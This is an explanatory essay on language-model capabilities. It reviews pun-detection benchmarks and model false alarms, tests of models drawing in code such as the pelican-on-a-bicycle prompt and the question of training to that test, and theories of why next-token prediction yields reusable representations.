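PunEval is a cleaned-up version of a widely used 2017 dataset. In its test set, 173 sentences contained one of these patterns, and 171 of them were puns. A program that labeled every sentence with one of these patterns a pun would have been right about 99% of the time on those sentences.

RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, probably depended on clues of this sort. After training on PunEval, it scored 92.5% there, almost equal to GPT-4o's best of 93.0%. (These are F1 scores, which combine the share of puns found with the share of "pun" answers that are right.) On two newer sets, each half puns and half altered puns, RoBERTa fell to 64.0% and 65.7%, below the 67% it would have scored by answering "pun" every time. GPT-4o fell only to 86.9% and 83.3%, so it was using something that carried over to the new sentences.

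PunnyPattern, a set of 1,200 sentences, matches 100 puns in each pattern with 100 non-puns in the same pattern. For example, it pairs "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" with a version in which the life "became chaotic". Based on the published scores, GPT-4o mistook about 2% of the non-puns in PunEval for puns, but more than 20% of those in PunnyPattern. The patterns "Doctor, Doctor", "never die" and "I used to" caused many false alarms, while sentences beginning "When the" caused few.

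PunBreak, the harder set, contains 200 puns and four ruined versions of each. The table shows the share of sentences that GPT-4o labelled correctly, with the fairy tale as the example. Each of the three columns uses a different prompt. One is only a yes-or-no question, another puts a definition of puns and six examples before the question, and the longest also tells GPT-4o to name the pun word and the alternative word.

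| Last word or words | Change to the pun | Bare question | Definition and examples | Must also name both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dragon | None (a real pun) | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| wyvern | Synonym of the pun word | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| prolong | Synonym of the alternative word | 23% | 33% | 59% |
| brag gone | Nonsense that sounds similar | 9% | 13% | 33% |
| tick | Random word | 24% | 26% | 58% |
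| (unrelated sentence) | Control, never a pun | 88% | 91% | 99% |

GPT-4o was the best of the seven models overall, but even with the best prompt it accepted two-thirds of the "brag gone" type as puns.

Five native English speakers examined the models' explanations for their false alarms, 80 each from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o proposed a meaning that nothing in the sentence supported in 66 of its 80 explanations, and in 50 the two words were not similar enough to make a pun. In only nine, it gave a word a meaning that the word doesn't have. One model explained "tendency to wyvern" as a play on "wizen", meaning to shrivel. It defined both words correctly, but shrivelling made no sense in a sentence about fairy tales.

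DeepSeek-R1 made a more revealing mistake with a ruined pun about whether a computer-literate dog's bark would be worse than his "octet". It called this a pun on "octet" and "bite". The original word was surely "byte", which sounds like "bite" and is another name for an octet. R1 probably repaired the joke by going from "octet" to "byte" to "bite". A person who knew the original might do the same, but would probably notice that somebody had spoiled it.

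This kind of repair complicates the question of whether the models had seen the jokes before. Many of the puns in PunBreak, like the jokes in the 600-joke study, had been online for years. Familiarity should help a model explain the original pun, but it could hurt when the pun has been ruined, because the model may respond to the version it memorized instead of the one it was given. Low scores on PunBreak could therefore come partly from contamination, which usually inflates scores.

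Some of the labels are also debatable. In one supposed non-pun, a circus lion won't eat clowns because they taste "humorous". An annotator rated it 1 out of 5, meaning a very poor pun, although 0 was available for no pun. PunBreak has no human score, so it is hard to know how far below ordinary readers a score of 33% is.

### Missing knowledge or a habit of agreeing

GPT-4o rarely misses a real pun on PunBreak, but it constantly accepts false ones. One possible explanation is that it doesn't understand puns well enough to notice when one is broken. Two of the three prompts included a definition, but a model can define a concept and still misapply it. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect a second cause, which they did not test. Post-training rewards answers that people like, and people tend to like agreement, so a model may lean towards yes when asked whether a sentence contains a pun.

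The control sentences count against the simplest form of this idea, since a model that agreed with everything would have found puns in them too. It could still lean towards yes when a case is doubtful. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can separate such a leaning from a poor ability to tell two things apart. The ability is measured by

d′ = z(share of real puns accepted) − z(share of false puns accepted),

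where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A judge who becomes more cautious accepts fewer of both, and d′ stays the same. A judge who gets better at telling them apart has a higher d′.

Applied to GPT-4o's results, with the four kinds of ruined pun taken together, the formula gives this:

| Prompt | Real puns accepted | Ruined puns accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 99% | 83% | 1.4 |
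| Definition and examples | 97% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Must also name both words | 93% | 54% | 1.4 |

The values of d′ are rough, especially the first, which depends on one or two missed puns out of 200. But they hardly change, while the share of ruined puns accepted falls by almost 30 points. Having to name the words seems to have reduced GPT-4o's strong bias towards answering yes without making it better at telling real puns from ruined ones. Even with no bias, a model with a d′ of 1.4 would still mislabel about a quarter of an even mix of real and ruined puns.

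A bias towards answering "pun" could come from the training data rather than from a tendency to agree with the questioner. Almost every sentence of the form "Old … never die, they just …" in that data is a pun, so a model could learn to expect one. The two causes would have different effects when the question is reversed. If the model is agreeing with the questioner, asking whether something is *not* a pun should push it towards answering that nothing is.

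Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Did There*, ran this test on puns that combine a picture with a caption. In one pun, two pears hold hands above the words "We make a great pear". In the matching non-pun, the fruits are apples and the caption changes to fit. The set has 445 puns and 890 non-puns.

LLaVA-v1.6, an older open model, behaved as the agreement explanation predicts, with its answers depending almost entirely on how the question was worded. When asked whether the texts were puns, it classified 97% of the sound puns and 98% of their matching non-puns as puns. When the question was reversed, those figures fell to about 5% and 4%.

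By contrast, GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, accepted 62% of non-puns under the original question and 42% when the question was reversed, and it still recognised 91% of the real puns. The wording therefore accounts for only about a third of its false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed even less.

GPT-5.1 improved much more when it had to explain the pun and give both words with their meanings. It then accepted only 9% of the non-puns, although it also recognised fewer of the real ones, 79% instead of 93%. Its d′ rose from about 1.2 to 2.2, so it was better at telling puns from non-puns and wasn't just rejecting more of both. GPT-5.1 evidently had information that could expose many of the false puns but didn't use it well when it only had to answer yes or no. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply didn't know how these puns work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse,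 accepting 65% of the non-puns even when it had to explain them.

Models can overrate humour even when they aren't asked a yes-or-no question that they could simply agree with. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) had models rate replies in Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. The models gave high marks to replies that had nothing to do with the prompt, though people had rated those replies as not funny. The models' ratings of funniness correlated most strongly with novelty, while people's correlated most strongly with empathy. A model that treats anything unexpected as funny might well accept "a tendency to wyvern".

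The better models seem to go wrong less because they tend to agree than because they don't check whether the sentence supports both meanings, even when they have the facts to do so. This conclusion rests on one set of picture puns, and nobody seems to have tested PunBreak with the question reversed.

Published scores are also for much older models than the ones people now use. A non-exhaustive search in October 2026 found no results for the leading models of 2026 on the 600 jokes, PunnyPattern or PunBreak. The newest leading models with scores on any similar test were the three from late 2025 that Xu and colleagues used. *PunGraph* came out in September 2026, but the large models in its comparison are GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Su and colleagues used the much newer GPT-5.5 to help sort the puns in their new collection by type, but they didn't test it.

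## Controlled tests of drawing by language models

A drawing is easier to judge than an explanation of a joke, because anyone can see whether the horn is on the unicorn's head. It is harder to tell what the drawing reveals about the model's training. A chat assistant can make a picture by writing code, for example in TikZ or in SVG, a similar language that web browsers can display. It can also use an image generator, which produces the pixels directly. Developers train image generators on huge numbers of captioned pictures, so a good picture of a frog from one of them doesn't show what a model can learn about frogs from text. A drawing in code can show this if the model that wrote it was never trained on images.

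### Rabbits with four ears

In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked ChatGPT for pictures of 17 odd objects, usually giving it three tries at each and telling it what was wrong after each failure. The pictures probably came from DALL-E 3, a separate image generator that, according to Marcus and Davis (2024), OpenAI had built into ChatGPT a year earlier.

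ChatGPT failed on 11 of the 17 drawing tasks. When asked for a rabbit with four ears, it drew three pictures of rabbits with two ears, and the ears got larger each time. When asked for a violin with strings but no bridge, it correctly wrote that the strings would lie flat against the body, but it drew a violin with a bridge.

Davis (2025) repeated the requests the following July, and only four of the 11 failed again. The rabbit had four ears on the first attempt. ChatGPT still couldn't draw a bicycle with no wheels and an unbroken chain, and it failed a new request for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned.

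These numbers don't show how often image generators fail in general, because the requests came from a collection that an earlier generator had failed in 2022. In the violin example, ChatGPT's text contained the right information but its picture didn't, so the picture is poor evidence of what the language model had learned. A correct picture would have been equally poor evidence, because the image generator could have learned about violins from photographs.

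### A ball on a table, in numbers

A model that draws in code has to supply every position itself. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) had language models draw on a canvas of 24 rows and 24 columns. The commands below come from that paper, but the scene, a red ball on a table in front of a window, is an invented example.

```
canvas.fill('white')
canvas.rect(2, 8, 9, 8, 'sky_blue')
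canvas.rect(14, 3, 2, 18, 'brown')
canvas.rect(16, 5, 6, 2, 'brown')
canvas.rect(16, 17, 6, 2, 'brown')
canvas.circle(10, 12, 3, 'red')
```

The four numbers for a rectangle are its top row, its left column, its height and its width. For a circle they are the row and column of the centre, then the radius. After the white background come the window, the table top, two legs and the ball. The picture is right only if several relations hold between the numbers:

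- **Contact.** The table top starts at row 14, so the lowest row of the ball has to be 13. With a radius of 3, the centre must be at row 14 − 1 − 3 = 10. A ball with a radius of 5 would need its centre at row 8.
- **Direction.** Rows count downwards from the top, so "on the table" means a smaller row number. In TikZ a larger number is higher, and a model that kept to that habit would put the ball under the table.
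- **Joining.** The table top is two rows thick, so the legs start at row 16. Both legs are six rows long, so they reach the floor together.
- **Order.** Later shapes cover earlier ones. If the window came last, it would hide all but the bottom three rows of the ball.

A model could learn these relations from text, since programs, geometry lessons and furniture descriptions all contain them. Writing code that gets them right requires some information about space, but not about what a ball looks like in sunlight or how it rolls.

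### Drawing by models of text

*A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) turned demonstrations like GPT-4's unicorn into a systematic test. It used GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5, all now long out of date. This version of GPT-4 couldn't take images as input, though outsiders couldn't confirm that it had been trained without them. Each model wrote code in four languages, including TikZ, to draw items from three groups: 1,500 arrangements of shapes, 1,000 common objects and 1,000 scenes described in photo captions.

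CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, ranked all the captions in a group by how well they fitted a drawing, and the drawing scored well if the right caption came near the top. Scores were highest for shapes, lower for objects and lowest for scenes, but the language models could combine unrelated things, as in a birthday cake shaped like a car, and draw a row of bicycles side by side. They did badly on textures, exact shapes and places where one object touches another, and all of them struggled to draw digits.

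CLIP's rankings agreed well with people's ratings (a correlation of 0.82), but they may not test layout strictly. Nedungadi and colleagues point out that models of this type tend to treat a caption as a bag of words. If the caption describes a ball on a table, a picture of a ball under a table might score nearly as well as the correct one because it contains the same objects.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reverse skill. People had two minutes to draw an object or a scene on a screen, and the software recorded their strokes as code. The models had to pick what the code showed from a list of five options. The drawings were new, so no model could have seen them in training, and the code had no comments or names that revealed the subject.

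| Percentage correct (guessing gives 20%) | 162 objects | 113 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Davinci version | 13.6 | 22.1 |
| GPT-3.5, Turbo version | 22.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4 | 23.4 | 21.2 |

Only the 38% for scenes is clearly better than guessing. People can usually recognise anything they can draw, but these models failed to recognise things that they drew quite well. Most of the failures were on unusual depictions, and a freehand sketch recorded stroke by stroke is also very different from the tidy code that programmers publish. A later test, *SVGenius* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025), instead used published icons, which models could read only as SVG code, and asked about the colours, shapes, positions and numbers of things in them. GPT-4o answered 83% of questions correctly for the simplest icons but only 42% for the most complex, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

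In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave a model its own code, told it that the code didn't represent the object accurately, and asked how it could do better. They repeated this up to 20 times. The model never received the picture and was never told what was wrong, yet its drawings improved, and those by GPT-3.5 came close to GPT-4's in quality. The revised drawings also beat the best of 20 separate attempts, so luck doesn't explain the improvement. GPT-3.5 must have had information about these objects that it didn't use in its first drawings.

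### From drawings to photographs

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the drawings were useful for training a vision network, which takes pictures as input. They collected 80,000 drawings by the language models and blended them to make 1.3 million images, then trained the network on these images without labels. It was trained to produce similar internal descriptions for two altered copies of the same image and different descriptions for different images.

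The researchers then froze the network and trained one simple layer on top of it to sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. If the network had learned nothing useful for photographs from the drawings, this layer should have done about as badly as one trained on top of an untrained network did.

| Images used to train the network | Photographs sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
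| Drawings by language models | 36.2% |
| Textured patterns from programs written by people | 44.8% |
| Those patterns and the drawings | 46.0% |
| Photographs of places | 55.6% |

The drawings clearly helped, but so did fractals, which contain no frogs or bicycles, so much of the gain must come from general features such as edges and outlines. The textured patterns did better than the drawings, and adding the drawings to them gained only 1.2 percentage points. The final layer also learned its categories from labelled photographs, so the network didn't need to learn what a frog looks like from the drawings.

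The experiment is therefore good evidence that language models can produce pictures with some of the visual structure of the real world, but weak evidence that they know what particular things look like. Training another network on the same shapes scattered at random would have helped show whether the arrangement of the shapes contributed anything.

### Pelicans on bicycles

As with the unicorn, a good drawing in code may come from memory. A model that has seen hundreds of cats in SVG can write another without working out where the ears go. The models in Sharma and colleagues' study drew the same concept in four languages and in many different ways, so they weren't reproducing a single stored program for each concept, but a model that remembered many programs could also produce this variety.

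One way round this is to ask for something that nobody has drawn. Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read weblog, introduced the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" in *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024), partly because he was fairly sure that no such SVG files existed. He has since used it often on new models, and 163 of his posts are tagged for it. Such drawings now exist, and readers regularly ask him whether AI companies train their models to produce them.

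In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) wrote that the labs would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and much worse results would reveal the training. He added that even the best pelicans still looked awful, and that an OpenAI employee had denied optimising for SVG art.

The point about awful pelicans was soon out of date. In February 2026, Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, called that Google model's pelican "really good" and probably the best he had seen. A week later, Willison noted, Google's Jeff Dean published a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and an ostrich on roller skates. A company that practised on such a range of animals and vehicles would pass Willison's check. When a Qwen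 model later drew a better pelican than Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Willison had a "little glint of suspicion" and gave both models a prompt he had kept secret, a flamingo riding a unicycle. A secret prompt is a better check, but it can be used only once.

Castillo (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts and ran each prompt three times on each of seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well they went together.

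Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. Pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw, so Castillo also estimated how much better each company's model drew them than their difficulty would predict. Only one of the 21 estimates was statistically significant, Gemini's advantage of 0.27 points on bicycles. About one significant result in 21 would be expected by chance. The largest advantage on the pelican on a bicycle was GLM-5.2's 0.35 points, which could also be due to chance.

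This is decent evidence that no single company trained heavily on the famous prompt. It can't exclude a small effect, because the margins of error were about 0.6 points either way. The adjusted estimates also compare each company with the average of the seven, so they would still be near zero if all seven had trained equally on pelicans. Castillo also says that a model trained on SVG in general would look the same as one that was simply good at drawing.

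### A canvas with no published drawings

Nedungadi and colleagues avoided SVG because models see a great deal of it in pretraining, and developers increasingly include it in later training. Instead, they used a drawing language with only six commands, which fill the background, colour one square, or draw a rectangle, circle, line or polygon. Nobody had published pictures in this language, so a model could not copy one. They tested eight openly available models that work only with text and code, all much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

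The test has two parts, because a bad drawing could come from bad planning or from bad code. In the translation task, the prompt gives the position, size and colour of every shape and never names the object. The ball above would be a red circle centred at row 10, column 12, with a radius of 3. The score is the average over all n parts of the picture of

overlap = area shared by the correct part and the drawn part / area covered by either.

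If a model put the ball one row too low and drew the other four parts correctly, the ball would score about 0.65 and the whole picture about 0.93. Randomly placed shapes scored 0.07 on average.

In the layout task, the model had to decide where to place things. It received 150 prompts, such as a yellow sun with eight rays or a small white hexagon inside a large teal one, and drew each 11 times. Two models that can interpret images rated the drawings from 0 to 5. Nedungadi and colleagues then repeated the task in SVG and reduced those pictures to the same 24 by 24 grid of squares, so that they wouldn't get higher ratings just for being sharper.

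| Model (billions of parameters) | Translation (0 to 1) | Layout on the canvas (0 to 5) | Change in layout score with SVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 (32) | 0.99 | 3.57 | +0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32) | 0.99 | 3.44 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (14) | 1.00 | 3.30 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 (27) | 0.99 | 2.92 | +0.26 |
| GLM-4 (9) | 0.99 | 2.87 | +0.39 |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 0.98 | 2.41 | +0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.93 | 2.03 | +0.51 |
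| CodeLlama (34) | 0.98 | 1.75 | +0.76 |

All eight models could turn a stated plan into code almost perfectly, so their large differences in layout must come mostly from deciding what to draw where. CodeLlama scored 0.98 for translation but ranked last for layout, and 12% to 27% of its layout drawings were little more than a single colour, depending on the type of prompt. The layout scores shown are from the stricter of two judges. The other gave scores about a point higher but ranked the models in the same order. When two people agreed on which of two drawings was better, the stricter judge agreed with them on 61 of 74 pairs.

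SVG raised the average score by 0.37 points. Nedungadi and colleagues attribute this to the SVG in the models' training data, and call the SVG scores inflated. That is plausible, but the SVG instructions also offered ellipses and free-form curves, which the canvas has no commands for, and positions ran from 0 to 512 instead of 0 to 23. Some of the gain may come from the extra shapes and finer positioning. A fairer test would compare SVG with an invented language that has all the same features under unfamiliar names.

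The new canvas also doesn't fully rule out memory. The translation task shows that these models can put a known arrangement into the six commands, so a model that remembered the layout of a cat from SVG could redraw it on the canvas. But using a remembered layout in an unfamiliar language is more than copying and begins to look like knowledge. A bigger weakness is that some prompts give away much of the answer. The prompt for a sitting cat mentions a rounded body, two triangular ears, two dot eyes, a small nose and a tail curled to one side, so the model still has to place the parts but doesn't have to know what parts a cat has.

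Nedungadi and colleagues also looked for a plan inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to take a language model's internal activity before it wrote any code and predict which regions of the canvas it would draw in. For all eight models, this probe did better than one given only the words of the prompt. In GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B, which they examined more closely, the probe could predict the layout that the other models would typically draw for the prompt, but not how the model's own drawing would differ from that layout.

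They then took drawings by the same two models, kept the first shape, and added the model's own second shape either where the model had put it or somewhere else. When this second shape had completed the original picture, GLM-4 added something more 85% of the time if the shape was moved and 44% if it wasn't. For Gemma, the figures were 41% and 2.5%. Only the coordinates had changed, so the models were using the positions of shapes already in the code. The two experiments suggest that these models start with a rough, conventional layout and settle the details as they draw.

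### Models trained on images

Nedungadi and colleagues had to use fairly small, older models partly because many leading models can now take images as input, which means they were trained on images. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite examined the drawings in Castillo's test, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the test of picture puns. In Glaser's *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, Gemini 3 Pro took screenshots of its own SVG pelican and revised the code over several versions. If such a model draws a good pelican, it may have learned the shape of the beak from photographs. The drawing is still evidence that the model has information about pelicans, but not that it learned this information from text alone.

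Some models score highly on newer drawing tests. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 3,200 prompts to test whether models could combine common objects in SVG with the right colours, positions and numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, scored 80 out of 100 for placing objects correctly relative to each other on the page, and 74 for placing them in front of or behind each other, which depends on drawing them in the right order. GPT-4o scored 50 and 37. Models were better at drawing the right total number of objects than the right number of each kind, such as three apples and four bananas. Both Claude and GPT-4o can take images as input, so these scores measure how well they draw but don't show where that skill came from.

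Even a model that takes only text may have learned from images indirectly. Chen and colleagues gave further training to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model whose average score on the same test was 8.8. Qwen wrote SVG code for a caption, a program turned the code into a picture, and a vision model trained on captioned images scored how well the picture matched the caption. Qwen never received the picture, but the training adjusted its parameters according to the scores. Its average rose to 60.8, above that of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. The vision model's information about what things look like reached Qwen only through the scores. A researcher who uses a drawing as evidence of what a model learned from text therefore has to know how its developers trained it after pretraining, as well as whether it can take images.

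## Why predicting text might produce reusable representations

Pretraining adjusts a model only to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why it should also supply information that helps to explain a joke or place a horn on a unicorn. One claim is that developers train models to predict text because they want representations that will be useful for other tasks. Another is that the training itself favours such representations, whatever the developers want. Their papers can settle the first claim, but the developers' hopes aren't evidence for the second.

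### How prediction became a means to something else

Text prediction began as a way to measure language rather than to train models. ML Frontiers' *The Objective Wars* recounts how Claude Shannon, in 1951, had people guess the next character of a passage from the 100 or so before it. From their guesses, he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

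By 2017, researchers at OpenAI were predicting text to obtain representations. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews. It read one byte at a time, roughly one character, and carried 4,096 numbers, called units, forward from each byte to the next. The researchers chose reviews because they wanted good information about sentiment, but they used no sentiment labels in training.

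One of the units tracked whether the review was favourable so far. A cut-off on this unit alone classified 92.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at a high or low value while the network wrote, the reviews were mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable. This is close to what a model would need to track approval in "tiktoken is great!", since the unit both varied with approval and affected what the network wrote next. But on reviews of businesses, thousands of extra labelled examples hardly improved the results, and the network did badly at judging how closely two descriptions of pictures were related.

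A year later, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues had a broader aim in the first GPT paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They wanted "a universal representation that transfers with little adaptation to a wide range of tasks". They pretrained a network on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then trained it further on each task. Its average score was 74.7, against 59.9 for the same kind of network without pretraining.

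To explain why this worked, the paper also hypothesized that the model learns to do many of the tasks because doing them improves its predictions. To check, the researchers tested the model before any further training. For sentiment, they added the word "very" to a review and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Scores on tests like this rose steadily during pretraining. That fits the hypothesis, but task performance and prediction could improve together without one depending on the other, so the second claim needs an argument about the training itself.

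### The loss as the size of a file

The loss is the average penalty per token, also called the cross-entropy. With logarithms to base 2, it comes out in bits:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(token i | all tokens before it), summed over the N tokens of the text.

This number also measures how well the model can compress text. Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same model. Standard coding methods can give shorter codes to tokens to which the model assigns higher probability, so that a token with probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The loss is then the average number of bits per token in the compressed file. A model that predicts the text better therefore produces a smaller file, not counting the space needed for the model itself.

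The loss can't fall to zero, because writers are never fully predictable. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) splits the loss into the uncertainty in the text itself and the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, which is the only part training can reduce.

Shannon's figures suggest what a text predictor would have to learn to match people. A predictor that knows only that there are 27 characters (the letters and the space) needs 4.75 bits per character. Knowing how common each character is lowers this to about 4.1, and counting pairs and then triples of characters lowers it to 3.6 and 3.3. People needed only about one bit. Counting longer sequences would help a little, but much of the remaining difference presumably comes from people's knowledge of vocabulary, grammar and facts about the world.

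Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, drew a stronger conclusion in a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates the conversation to the day after GPT-4's launch. In the transcript published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that a network that compresses text really well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". His best-known example is a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page, and the model has to predict the name. To give the right name a high probability, a model would have to follow the plot, the clues and the characters' motives.

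A few weeks later, in a talk published by Stanford eCorner (2023), Sutskever called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding". His detective novel example is more interesting as a claim about causes, that training a model to predict the culprit's name will produce something inside it that keeps track of the plot. If understanding just means accurate prediction, the example adds nothing to the definition. How strongly training pushes the model to track the plot depends on how often it has to predict such a name.

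### What a rare fact is worth

Suppose that in some sentence, a model that knows a certain fact gives the right token a probability of 0.90, and a model that doesn't gives it 0.25. (The figures are invented.) The fact then saves

log₂(0.90 / 0.25) = log₂ 3.6 ≈ 1.85 bits

each time it matters. If it matters once in 10,000 tokens, the saving averaged over the whole text is 1.85 / 10,000, or about 0.0002 bits per token.

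A fact that matters only once in 10,000 tokens would still have come up as many as 590 million times in Olmo 3's pretraining, which covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

| How often the fact matters | Occasions in 5.9 trillion tokens | Average saving per token |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 tokens | 590 million | 0.0002 bits |
| Once in 10 million tokens | 590,000 | 0.0000002 bits |
| Once in 6 billion tokens | About 1,000 | 0.0000000003 bits |

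A model's average loss is therefore almost no evidence of whether it has learned a particular rare fact. Learning three million facts of the rarest kind in the table would lower the average loss by 0.001 bits, a difference between two models that most people would ignore.

The calculation also gives the best reason to expect reusable representations. A network has a limited number of parameters, so it gains most by using them for whatever lowers the loss most often. Suppose tracking a writer's approval saves only 0.1 bits on one token in 20. That averages 0.005 bits per token, about 27 times the saving from the most common fact in the table. A representation shared by many predictions saves bits on all of them, while a stored answer to one question saves bits only when that question comes up. By the same reasoning, smaller models should lose rare facts first. This is consistent with the joke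 tests, in which only the small models missed the Tide Pod craze.

A model can learn a fact even if knowing it reduces average loss only slightly. When the fact matters, a model without it incurs a penalty of two bits, and training adjusts the parameters as strongly as for any other token with a probability of 0.25. But these occasions are rare, and training makes many unrelated adjustments between them. More text helps, and Borchmann (2025) notes in *Language Models Model Language* that larger training sets improve a model's estimates of how often things occur, especially for rare items.

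A detective novel of 100,000 tokens might reveal the murderer's name only once. If there are five suspects, raising the probability of the right name from 0.2 to 0.9 at that point reduces the total prediction loss for the book by about 2.2 bits. That alone would hardly be enough to train a model to follow a plot. Sutskever's argument works only if the same abilities also help predict ordinary sentences, such as those describing what a character does after being lied to. They probably do, but a single example can't establish this for text in general.

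### What a best predictor has to keep apart

There is a more formal version of the argument, which doesn't depend on novels. It comes from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that physicists developed for studying chaotic systems. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, sort all possible histories of a process into groups. Histories A and B belong to the same group if and only if

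P(future | A) = P(future | B) for every possible future.

They call these groups causal states and prove that the groups are the most economical representation that allows accurate prediction. A best predictor must distinguish between all the causal states, though it can also make finer distinctions.

The condition covers the whole future, although training penalizes a language model's predictions one token at a time. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give an example that shows why in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A process repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a new random bit each time, so it might produce 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0. A model that starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where it is in the pattern.

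- After reading "0 1", it can be certain that the random bit is next, because a random bit is always followed by 0. The next bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the one after that is certainly 0.
- After reading "1 0", it can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new round. The next bit is again 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the one after that is 1 with a probability of 75%.

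If a model remembered only "fifty-fifty" in both cases, it would predict the next bit as well as possible but lack information it needed to predict the bit after that.

An ideal reader would keep a belief state, which is a probability for each position in the pattern, and update it by Bayes' rule after every token x:

new belief in position j = Σᵢ (old belief in i) × P(x, then j | i) / (the same sum added up over all j).

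Shai and colleagues looked for belief states in small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. One of their processes produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are the same. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. After training a transformer on this process, they fitted a linear formula that converts the network's internal activity into belief states, then measured how far apart the network placed each pair of states. These distances closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but not the differences in next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31).

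So the network had kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. For this process, the distinctions appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers. They were largely gone from the last layer, which only has to predict the next bit. On another process, the researchers shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched their inputs, and the formula then found nothing. This makes it unlikely that the method would find any pattern the researchers looked for, whether or not it was there.

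The experiment tests the theory directly, but only on very small processes, with three to five hidden positions and two or three different tokens. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network uses the belief states, and the states count as representations in the sense used here only if it does. For real language, the researchers expect the ideal belief states to need more numbers than a model has room for. A model would then have to compress them, and the theory doesn't determine what it would drop. One guess, based on the saving per token, is that it would drop rare distinctions first.

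The theorem also does not directly establish what transformers represent. A recurrent network, like the one with the sentiment unit, must keep everything it will need later in its current state. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could wait to distinguish some histories until it needs to. Shai and colleagues present their account of transformers as a hypothesis that the experiments support. If it holds, two models that both come close to the best possible prediction must distinguish many of the same histories, which is one reason some researchers expect different models to arrive at similar representations.

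### The same loss with different uses

The theorem covers which histories a best predictor must distinguish, but not how it represents them. An impossibly large table with the right probabilities for every history would predict perfectly. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related argument that the objective used to train a system doesn't describe how the finished system works, just as people evolved to reproduce but don't do sums by thinking about reproduction. The essay uses this argument against those who dismiss models as mere predictors, but it applies equally to anyone who infers a good internal model of the world from a good prediction score.

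Liu and colleagues tested how much the form matters. They generated sentences from an artificial grammar, so they could calculate the true probabilities and the lowest possible loss. Their networks learned to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides, a slightly different task from predicting the next word. They then used a simple classifier to identify the grammatical category at a particular place in the sentence from each network's internal activity.

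| Source of the representation | Loss (lowest possible is 3.196) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true probabilities themselves | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two networks had the same design and nearly the same loss, but one was about seven points better on both tasks. The last row stands for the giant table, which predicts perfectly but was the least useful for anything else. Its probabilities may still contain much of the information about grammar, but in a form that a simple classifier can't easily extract.

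These results are evidence against the idea that good prediction guarantees reusable representations, but they give some reason to expect such representations from ordinary training. Nobody designed the first network's training to prepare it for tasks A and B, yet it did better than the alternatives. Larger networks also did better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

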